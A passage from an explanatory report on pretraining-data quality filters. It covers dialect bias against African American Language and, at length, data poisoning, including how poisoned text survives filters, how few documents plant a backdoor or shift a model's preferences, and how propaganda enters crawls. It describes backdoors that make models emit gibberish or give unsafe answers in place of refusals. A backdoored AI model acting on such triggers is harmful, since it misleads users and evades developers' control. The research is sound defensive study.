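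The two studies are compatible because Fang's team held computation fixed while Mohri's let it grow. They also fit Reflection's experience with Beam, where the best cut-off became looser in larger runs. As computation grows, developers have a practical reason to keep more of the web, which would bring back some of the writers that strict filters exclude. But they will probably set the new cut-offs with the same tests, which don't measure whether enough of any particular group's writing has been brought back.

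### Do models serve speakers of African American Language worse?

There is evidence that the filters' preferences change what trained models can do, at least in some products. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They used a program based on linguists' descriptions of dialects to rewrite shoppers' questions in five varieties of English, including AAL, and made further versions without punctuation or with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

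Rufus gave lower-quality answers to the dialect versions, and typing errors made the problem worse. In one example, the researchers asked on a jacket's page whether it was machine washable. Rufus answered correctly from the care instructions when they used standard grammar, but offered links to other jackets when they asked "this here jacket machine washable?"

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gives less clear-cut results. It tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, by having them continue sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Given the instruction in AAL, the models almost never refused. Their answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia's text than with a standard instruction, but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Only the short instruction was in dialect, so the results are little evidence of how well the models understand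 a longer request in AAL.

Haq and Saldías call models' poor handling of AAL "a direct result" of how little AAL pretraining datasets contain, citing *Data Caricatures* for the shortage. Their explanation is plausible, but *Data Caricatures* measured datasets and filters and did not train models to see what the filters changed.

Even if a shortage of AAL in the training data is the cause, quality classifiers may not be responsible for most of that shortage. Transcripts of everyday AAL conversation are already rare on the web, and word lists and language identifiers remove some of them.

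Other causes arise after pretraining. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers so that the chatbot learns to give ones people prefer. Haq and Saldías cite research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAL texts and often gave higher scores to WME. A chatbot could therefore learn to treat the dialect worse even if its pretraining data contained plenty of it. Rufus also looks up information in Amazon's catalogue, and a search that fails on an unusual phrase could return the wrong jackets even if the language model had interpreted the question correctly.

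### An experiment that would isolate the filter

To find out how much of the problem comes from a quality classifier, researchers would have to vary the classifier and hold everything else constant:

1. Take one crawl that has been through the same rules, language identification and deduplication.
2. Make three training sets of equal size: random pages, the classifier's top-scoring pages, and random pages with the same mixture of topics and formats as the top-scoring ones.
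3. Train identical models on each set, several times, to see how much results vary by chance.
4. Test the models with questions that native speakers have written in both AAL and WME, with the same meaning.
5. Give all the models the same later training and repeat the tests, to see whether any difference lasts.

The topic-matched set would help separate the effect of dialect from the effect of subject matter. If the model trained on that set did as badly in AAL as the model trained on the filtered set, the loss of topics would be the likely cause.

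The result to look for is a change in the gap between the two varieties. If *A* is a model's score in AAL and *W* its score in WME, the effect of the filter on the gap is

(*A*_filtered − *A*_random) − (*W*_filtered − *W*_random)

With invented scores:

| Training pages | WME | AAL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Filtered | 68 | 58 | 10 |

The effect here is 3 − 8 = −5. The filter has improved the model for speakers of both varieties but doubled the gap between their scores. A developer would judge the filter good for AAL speakers from the AAL score alone, but bad for them from the gap alone.

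Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a quality classifier; the closest match uses a harm filter. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, with and without documents that the Perspective classifier rated as toxic. They then measured how well each model predicted tweets from the collection that Blodgett's team had sorted by dialect.

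Even the model trained on unfiltered C4 did much worse on AAL-like tweets than on White-aligned tweets. Its loss, or average prediction error per token, was 5.53 on AAL-like tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, equivalent to perplexities of about 252 and 118. Toxicity filtering raised the loss for both groups, but more for the AAL-like tweets. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found that making models less toxic raised their perplexity most on AAL and on text that mentions minorities.

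This is good evidence that a filter's preferences can affect the trained model, but it doesn't show whether quality classifiers have the same effect. Perspective rated the AAL-like tweets as toxic more often than the others, and the strictest filter raised the loss by 34% on the most toxic documents but by only 7% on the least toxic. The extra loss on AAL-like tweets could therefore come from swearing as much as from grammar. A quality classifier removes different pages, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

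Loss is also a weak measure of how well a model serves people. The DeepMind researchers show that if a program screens a model's answers and always lets through at least a share *ε* of them, the loss can rise by at most −ln(*ε*) / *n* per token, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. For texts of 100 tokens, a program that blocked 99% of answers would raise the loss by at most about 0.046 per token. A small difference in loss can therefore come with a large difference in what a user gets, so the experiment needs to test how well models answer questions as well as how well they predict text.

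Penedo's team has already trained comparable models with and without the educational filter. Researchers could give those models a dialect test before training new ones.

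## Can poisoned text get a high quality score?

Data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it for training, to change or damage the model trained on it. A poisoner may want the model to repeat a false claim about a company or a politician, or to make more mistakes. Another aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. People also publish plenty of falsehoods without thinking about language models. That isn't poisoning, but a quality classifier gives a false page the same score whatever its author intended.

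Poisoned text has to survive the curation pipeline to have any effect, and as few as 250 documents may be enough to create a backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that quality filters are meant to remove low-quality or unnatural text, not to detect planted content.

### Why a false page can outscore a true one

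Take the invented word weights from the bridge-vote example again, and suppose that the council really did postpone the vote. "Approved" and "bridge" have a weight of zero, like every other word outside that short list:

| Sentence | True? | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council postponed the vote, according to officials. | Yes | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| The council approved the bridge, according to officials. | No | 1.1 | 0.75 |
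| lol the council put off the vote again, I knew it. | Yes | −3.0 | 0.05 |

The false sentence scores a little lower than the true newspaper sentence, but only because "postponed" has a positive weight. If "approved" had a higher weight than "postponed", the false sentence would score higher. In both cases, it scores far above the blogger's true sentence, because the classifier's only input is the text.

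Classifiers that use embeddings capture more of a text's meaning, so they could in principle learn that some claims are implausible. But the examples or ratings they are trained on would have to reflect accuracy, and FineWeb-Edu's prompt includes nothing about it.

A classifier might still remove some falsehoods indirectly, because much false text is also badly written. This effect seems weak, since the rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored unreliable news outlets about the same as reliable ones. It should be weaker still against a poisoner who writes carefully, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised pages' scores just by having a model rewrite them in Wikipedia's style.

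### A poisoning service with errors in two thirds of its output

The most direct test so far was in November 2026, when Zhang and colleagues examined tools that opponents of AI had built to interfere with training. One of them, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can set up their sites to send AI crawlers this output instead of the real page.

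The team collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. They set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable, which left 968 texts and 1,003 pieces of code. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 resembled software documentation and 7 resembled news.

To find out whether the output really contained errors, three annotators checked 322 documents. They looked for false facts, broken logic, references to software functions that don't exist, and misuse of functions that do:

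| Type | Documents checked | With at least one defect |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 158 | 110 (69.6%) |
| Code | 164 | 109 (66.5%) |
| Both | 322 | 219 (68.0%) |

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92. One defective text was a fluent report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Another gave advice about Python 3.20, which doesn't exist either.

Annotators found no defect in about three in ten of the texts. The figures below cover all 968, so some of the texts that passed a filter were probably harmless.

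### How the classifiers scored the text

Despite its errors, the service's text got an average score of 1.21 from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, slightly above the 1.14 for ordinary text from FineWeb. Both averages are far below the score of about 2.5 that a page needs to get into FineWeb-Edu, but they don't show how many of the poisoned texts would pass.

The result for DCLM's classifier is more worrying because it does use the cut-off. The classifier scored 42.6% of the service's text above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

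The documentation probably scored well because of its genre. DCLM's classifier favours explanatory answers, and technical documentation also explains how things work. Zhang's team suggest something similar for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which favours teaching material. The errors probably didn't raise the score, and accurate documentation might have scored as well or better. Still, widespread errors didn't stop text in a favoured genre from scoring nearly four times as well as the ordinary web.

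Perplexity filtering would not have helped. The service's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that ranks more predictable text higher would favour the poisoned text.

### Why the full pipeline removed what the classifier accepted

When Zhang and colleagues ran the same text through a reproduction of the whole DCLM pipeline, only 0.1% of it survived, or about one text out of 968. They also tried the pipelines behind FineWeb and C4, which use rules and no quality classifier:

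| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

In DCLM's pipeline, the rules run before the classifier. According to the team, one rule accounts for 97.2% of the removals of the service's text. It requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter, and documentation is often full of numbers and symbols. As a result, most of the texts the classifier would have accepted never reached it.

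This can't be the whole explanation, because at least 13.0% of the texts passed that rule, which is also part of FineWeb's pipeline. If DCLM's classifier had accepted 42.6% of those, about 5.5% of the texts would have survived, about fifty times the actual figure. Probably the rule removed the documentation, which the classifier tends to score highly, and the classifier removed much of the rest. Other rules in DCLM's pipeline may also have removed some texts.

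These results did not depend on the errors in the poisoned text. The team ran 2,000 pieces of real documentation of similar length, taken from seven open-source projects, through the same pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of them, compared with 1.6% of the service's imitation documentation. The rule protected the dataset from this poison by accident, and it also removed nearly all the genuine documentation.

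Most of the 13.0% that survived FineWeb's pipeline must have been texts that don't imitate documentation. In a sample of 50 texts, 82% imitated documentation. If that sample is representative, the pipeline must have kept about 65% of the rest, which was mostly imitation news, for the overall rate to reach 13.0%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is about twice the 33.2% of English pages that the pipeline kept from the raw crawl.

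The pipeline didn't improve the accuracy of the remaining texts, either. It kept 27 of the 158 audited texts, and 23 of those (85%) had defects, compared with 70% before filtering. With so few texts, the increase could be due to chance.

### Survival relative to ordinary pages

A low survival rate can be misleading, because a pipeline that removes almost everything will also remove almost all poison. DCLM's pipeline kept only 0.2% of the raw crawl in this test. It may have been stricter than the original, since the DCLM pipeline kept about 2% of the crawl text in experiments by Mohri's team. However, Mohri's team counted tokens, while Zhang's team counted pages.

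What determines the share of poison in the finished dataset is how its survival compares with that of everything else. If poison is rare, then

share after filtering ≈ share before filtering × (survival rate of poison / survival rate of ordinary pages)

For an English dataset, the ordinary pages to compare with are the English ones:

| Filter | Poisoning service | English pages from the raw crawl | Change in the poison's share |
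|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb's pipeline | 13.0% | 33.2% | × 0.4 |
| C4's pipeline | 50.8% | 46.8% | × 1.1 |
| DCLM's classifier alone | 42.6% | 11.2% | × 3.8 |

FineWeb's rules would cut this poison's share by more than half, and C4's would leave it roughly unchanged. DCLM's classifier, used alone, would nearly quadruple the share.

Developers have good reasons to relax the rule that removed most of the service's text, as CuraWeb's developers did with their own rule for technical pages. But doing so removes the accidental protection, and developers then have to rely on a classifier that may give the poisoned text a high score.

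### Code with errors passed almost as often as real code

Zhang's team filtered code with the public pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of raw files from the code-sharing site GitHub and 95.3% of The Stack, a curated collection of code. Of the audited documents it kept, 65.2% had defects, almost the same share as before filtering.

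The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. None of these steps tests whether a program does what it should. Nearly all of the service's code (99.7%) also followed the grammar of its programming language.

This result has two limits. StarCoder2's developers trained the model on files from public repositories, so somebody would have to upload the code to one of these before it could enter such a dataset. The pipeline also relies on rules, so the result doesn't show how a quality classifier for code would perform.

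### Random text and the page found in FineWeb

Another group of tools, called crawler tarpits, serves crawlers an endless maze of generated pages. They are mainly meant to waste the crawlers' time, but their text can end up in a dataset. One tarpit, Nepenthes, picks each word according to which words tend to follow one another in a source text. Short stretches of the result sound normal, but the whole makes no sense.

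DCLM's classifier passed meaningless pages from Nepenthes at about the same rate as real English pages. It rejected most of the Nepenthes pages that reached it, and the full pipeline kept 2.0%. But the classifier rejects most of what it scores, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that it stops poisoned text.

In one test, though, DCLM's classifier did better than FineWeb's rules. Zhang's team rebuilt the page layout of a blogger's tarpit and filled it with random text based on nineteenth-century scientific writing. The rules kept 91.9% of these pages, and the classifier rejected all of them. When the team changed superficial features of the layout one at a time, the share that passed the rules fell as low as 0%, although the text was nonsense in every version.

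A third tarpit, Iocaine, produced the opposite result. Its pages contain only titles and links, yet DCLM's classifier put 89.7% of them above its cut-off when the team scored them directly. In the full pipeline, none of them reached the classifier, because the language identifier removed 93.9% and a rule removed the rest. The pages probably scored high because they resemble neither set of examples that the classifier learned from, so their scores mean very little. DCLM's developers trained the classifier to choose among pages that had already passed the rules, so it can't be expected to replace those rules.

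Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve such text. Only 14 came from the poisoning service, and the other 550 came from Nepenthes and the blogger's tarpit. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so the figures are weak evidence of how widely other website owners use the tools.

The team then searched two crawls from the released FineWeb dataset, more than 443 million documents in total, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language identifier had given it a 98.5% probability of being English. Common Crawl had captured 34 maze pages in the crawl that contained this page, and the team's reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so one surviving page is about the expected number.

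This shows that generated text can get into a released training dataset, but not that it can get a high quality score, since FineWeb's developers didn't use a quality classifier. The FineWeb release couldn't have included Poison Fountain's output, because its last crawl is from June 2025 and Poison Fountain started in December 2025.

### Published attacks and their clean twins

The poisoning service's text differs from ordinary web pages in genre as well as accuracy. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing poison from three published attacks, in which every poisoned document has a clean counterpart. One attack plants a backdoor in a program that classifies film reviews, another in a tool that completes code, and the third in a chatbot that would otherwise refuse harmful requests.

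In every pipeline, the survival rates of poisoned and clean documents differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, with differences in both directions. Some poisoned documents survived more often than their clean versions, partly because the attack had replaced a brief refusal with a longer, fluent answer. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the two kinds of answer nearly the same score, 0.93 for the poisoned ones and 0.95 for the refusals.

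These pairs are better evidence that the filters don't respond to poison itself, and other researchers had already shown that the attacks work. But the attacks target other kinds of model or later stages of training. The documents are reviews, code samples and chatbot answers, so their survival rates don't predict how often a poisoned web page would pass the filters.

### Poison that a classifier did catch

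One earlier study seems to contradict all this. In *Winter Soldier* (June 2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues ran one of Nvidia's quality classifiers on text they had designed to poison a model. The classifier marked every poisoned document as low quality.

The poison was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both random strings of tokens, and plants other texts that push the model towards giving that response to that prompt. The pair itself appears nowhere in the data. A program writes the planted texts by repeatedly adjusting their tokens until training on them would change the model in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair.

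The program optimised the texts only for this effect on the model, without regard to readability. The published sample is a jumble of unrelated words, parts of names and stray punctuation. Developers train quality classifiers to remove such text. The sentences in Poison Fountain's output, by contrast, look normal, and the errors are in their meaning.

Bouaziz and colleagues state that they did not try to disguise the poison, and warn that further work could make it harder to detect. They don't report how many ordinary pages the classifier marked as low quality, so readers can't tell how much good text a developer would lose by using it as a defence.

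They suggest perplexity as a second way to catch the poisoned text, and report that its perplexity averages 8.6. That number is probably the logarithm of the perplexity, which would put the perplexity itself at about 5,400. An actual perplexity of 8.6 would mean the jumbled text was far more predictable than normal prose, and a perplexity filter would keep it.

### Attackers who know the classifier

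Poisoners can download the classifiers behind DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Dolma 3 and score a text before they publish it. Nobody seems to have tested how much they could raise the score of a whole poisoned web page this way while keeping its effect on a model. Two studies of similar questions suggest different answers.

Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned web comments by replacing existing comments in stored copies of real pages with short texts, averaging about 38 words. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. Of the pages whose comments had survived text extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% with the original comments, a difference that wasn't significant. Among the pages that reached the quality classifier, 47% passed it.

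The team then had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier versions had survived. The survival rate did not rise significantly.

This is mildly reassuring, but the classifier scores a whole page, and a short comment contributes little to the total, so rewording the comment can't help much if the rest of the page determines the score. For the same reason, a reasonably good page can pass the filter with an absurd comment on it. One page passed with a score about 300 times the cut-off for its topic, even though it included a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. A poisoner who writes the entire page, however, controls all the text that is scored.

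The other study concerns fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on a much smaller set of examples. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a quality filter that discarded 90% of the data removed openly harmful examples but kept over 90% of those they had optimised to pass it. Pretraining data also goes through text extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication, any of which could undo such changes. The result still suggests that Winter Soldier's reassuring finding may not hold against someone who aims for a high score.

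### Private filters and stronger judges

All the pretraining pipelines in these tests are public, and the large laboratories' own filters may perform better or worse. Reflection's in-house classifier beat the public ones on pages chosen because they tend to mislead classifiers, but it is unknown whether it would also beat them on deliberately false text. Keeping a filter private makes it harder for a poisoner to test a text in advance, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the filter works.

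Zhang and colleagues' audit suggests that it would be difficult to improve filtering by having a language model rate pages for accuracy and training a small classifier to imitate the ratings. They gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators, and the best agreed with the human labels only moderately (kappa 0.57). Three of the models got the overall share of defective documents about right, but partly by flagging the wrong documents.

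The models came closest to the annotators on nonexistent functions and false facts, which can appear in a single line. They more often missed broken logic and misused functions, which are errors that a reader has to follow the whole document to spot. None of the six was among the strongest models available by November 2026, so a stronger model might do well. But a small classifier trained on that model's ratings would still have only the text as input.

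## How much poison would reach a model, and would it matter?

A poisoned page with a high quality score may never reach a model, because a crawler can miss it or another filter can remove it. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that planted text gets from the web into a training dataset. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and adds text to other people's pages through public comment sections.

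### From a comment to a training dataset

The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

1. Outsiders can add text to the page (0.034). The team searched 181,857 crawled pages for comment sections and found them on 3.4%.
2. The added text survives text extraction (0.719), which discards some comments along with menus and other clutter.
3. The page passes the filters behind Dolma 3 (0.055).

The product is

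0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, a difference too small to affect their argument. The table follows a million crawled pages through the same steps, with the third probability split into its parts:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
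| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The quality classifier is the weakest of the three filters, removing 53% of the pages that reach it, compared with 71% for the rules and 60% for the language filter. An attacker could also largely avoid the language filter by choosing English pages. If all of those pages passed it and the other two removal rates stayed the same, about 14% of the pages would survive filtering instead of 5.5%.

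Filtering seems to have removed the poisoned pages because of their other content rather than the poison, since pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate (7.2%).

The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages. Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the much smaller dataset left after filtering. Because filtering removes most other pages too, the comparison understates how common the planted text could become. If pages with comments survive filtering as often as other pages, an attacker who reached all of them would have text in about 2.4% of the finished documents (0.034 × 0.719). No real attacker could reach them all, though, and each comment would be a small part of its document.

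The first probability is likely too high. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted comments from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the final figure would fall from 0.13% to 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would stop some of the remaining comments, but the team couldn't measure how many because it worked on stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites.

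The simulation also starts from pages that the crawler did visit, whereas an attacker would have to guess which pages it will visit next. The team's deduplication step compared whole documents, so it doesn't show whether Dolma 3's later removal of repeated passages would catch the same comment on many pages.

### What survives when a model rewrites the page

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, as Su and colleagues did with low-scoring text for Nemotron-CC. To see what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia:

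| Type of poison | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product beats a rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| Backdoor that unlocks unsafe answers | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Backdoor that produces gibberish | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Backdoor that makes a model repeat its instructions | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings that backdoors rely on, but it kept about two thirds of the claims. This makes sense because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning, which random strings don't have. In the poison meant to unlock unsafe answers, the trigger usually disappeared, but the unsafe text survived in 70% of cases.

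Rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style tends to raise its quality score, so a clumsy comment that makes a false claim could even score higher after being rewritten and still make that claim.

### Why advertisements don't reach the data

An attacker could also buy advertising to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it.

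The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do. Most advertisements now appeared, but usually inside separate frames whose text isn't part of the page. A few slots added text to the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. The result covers only automated advertising. A sponsored article that a site publishes as its own text would reach the crawler like any other article.

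### A backdoor from 250 documents

Even a few poisoned documents could matter if they get past the classifier. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents teaches the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

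The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

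Graf and colleagues combine this result with their own. At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a dataset. But the two figures are hard to combine because the studies used different kinds of text. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while Graf's simulated comments averaged about 38 words. Souly's team also put its documents straight into the training data, without filtering. Much of that text was gibberish, which filters are designed to remove, while Graf's survival rates are for readable comments.

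Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German.

Other teams have found backdoors that survive later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The gibberish backdoor survived chatbot training even when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data, but a backdoor meant to unlock unsafe answers did not survive, even at 0.1%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors from pretraining survived later training on clean data and were stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With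 2,500 poisoned documents, however, the backdoors were very weak.

### Making a model prefer one company

A poisoner may instead want to change what a model tells everyone, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data and kept the other 20 for testing.

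The test compares two versions of an answer, identical except that the companies' names are swapped. A model without a preference should assign the higher probability to the version that favours the first company about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that share, compared with a clean model of the same size. "Before" and "after" refer to instruction training, which teaches a model to answer users. That stage contained no poison.

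| Model size (parameters) | Stage | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | Before | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 65 million | After | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | Before | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 260 million | After | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | Before | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |
| 1.3 billion | After | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction training, the larger models were more sensitive to small amounts of poison. After it, they had lost most of the preference the poison had given them. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. With only 20 test questions per pair, the 2 or 3 points left in the largest model could be chance.

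These results are for poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison written as plain prose worked about as well before instruction training, but had no measurable effect on the largest model afterwards (−0.3 points).

The poisoned text was also very repetitive. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and its poison for each pair came from only 40 short texts, so each text must have appeared roughly 200 times at the lowest dose and 20,000 times at the highest. A real campaign would probably vary its wording more, and these experiments don't show whether that would strengthen or weaken the effect.

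Zhang, Rando and colleagues, however, found that preferences and false beliefs planted by poisoning 0.1% of the data persisted through later training. The two teams used different poison texts and different later training, and all their models were small by current standards, so it is unclear which result would hold for a large commercial model.

### Why a belief takes more poison than a backdoor

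The lowest dose that Graf's team gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Souly's poison made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while Graf's shifted a preference by 11 points, and most of that shift later disappeared.

In Souly's experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered and the percentage hardly did, probably because other text didn't compete with the poison. A backdoor's trigger is a phrase found almost nowhere else, so gibberish follows it almost every time it appears in training, and adding clean text doesn't change that. The model still needs enough examples to learn the pattern, and 100 were too few.

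A claim about Airbus has to compete with everything else that the training data contains about Airbus. If a dataset has *T* true statements on some point and an attacker adds *F* false ones, the false share is

*F* / (*T* + *F*)

For half the statements to be false, the attacker needs as many false ones as there are true ones. If the only accounts of the postponed bridge vote are the newspaper's report and the blogger's post, two false reports are enough. For the capital of France, the attacker might need millions. A larger dataset usually contains more true statements about a well-known subject, so the attacker needs more false ones too.

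Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how much the false share matters. They took models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that had already been pretrained, and trained them further on statements about 52 items of general knowledge, varying how many of the statements were false:

| False share of the statements | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
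| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55% |

The extra training used only these statements, so the percentages give the false share of statements about particular facts, not the share of poison in a whole dataset. At the same false share, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which complicates the explanation. A model's earlier familiarity with a fact therefore didn't prevent the shift once the false version was frequent enough.

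### Propaganda in the training data

Some governments already publish persuasive text in quantities few individual poisoners could match. The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that resemble news sites. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into training data than to reach human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's pages.

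An audit cited in that report found that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. But chatbots can find such claims by searching the web while answering, so this isn't evidence that the claims were in their training data.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is far more than the 564 documents from anti-AI tools that Zhang and colleagues found there, but even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

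DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly skew" models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but the researchers couldn't test for an effect. The model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, learned from text published up to December 2023, and most of the network's articles are newer. They could test it on older propaganda, by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest:

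| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Pages from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media | Empty pages | No |

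Like the advertisements, the Glassbridge articles failed because they load only when a browser runs the page's code. The Doppelgänger result suggests that a model won't necessarily memorise a page that is in the archive. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The model may also have learned the RT article from a copy on another site rather than from RT's own page.

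There is much more evidence about openly published state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor for state-funded or state-run outlets, from the BBC to RT. These outlets supplied 0.19% to 0.6% of the English pages, depending on the year, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. More than half of that 17.8% came from government-controlled outlets.

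In the English data, government-controlled outlets' share of all state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets began blocking crawlers. These figures use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year, but the 2022 classifications give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. State media can affect a model in the same way as deliberate poison, even though it isn't necessarily false and its publishers write mainly for people.

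The best evidence of such an effect comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open dataset made from web crawls, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copies.

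The team then trained Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on additional scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. A figure of 50% would mean no change. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media had a smaller effect, even though the team had matched them to the scripted ones by topic and date.

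That is a large effect from few documents, but Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so there was little else to offset the articles. They also came at the end of pretraining, with no clean pretraining text after them to dilute their effect. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles the training of commercial models.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect. When given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from Chinese state media, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. In a comparison of 37 countries, models also tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Good Authority, a political science website, reports the same pattern for the newer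 GPT-5.5. The pattern is a correlation, and differences in culture or later training could explain part of it.

None of these studies measured how quality classifiers score propaganda. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports that pages from sites linked to the Pravda network were 15 times as common in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron dataset as in the low-quality part (30 per million documents compared with 2). But the list of sites used to identify these pages matches some from as early as 2013, long before the network's English site appeared, and Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matching documents in Common Crawl as hardcore propaganda. The difference may therefore show only that the classifiers score news highly.

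## What can developers do about exclusion and poisoning?

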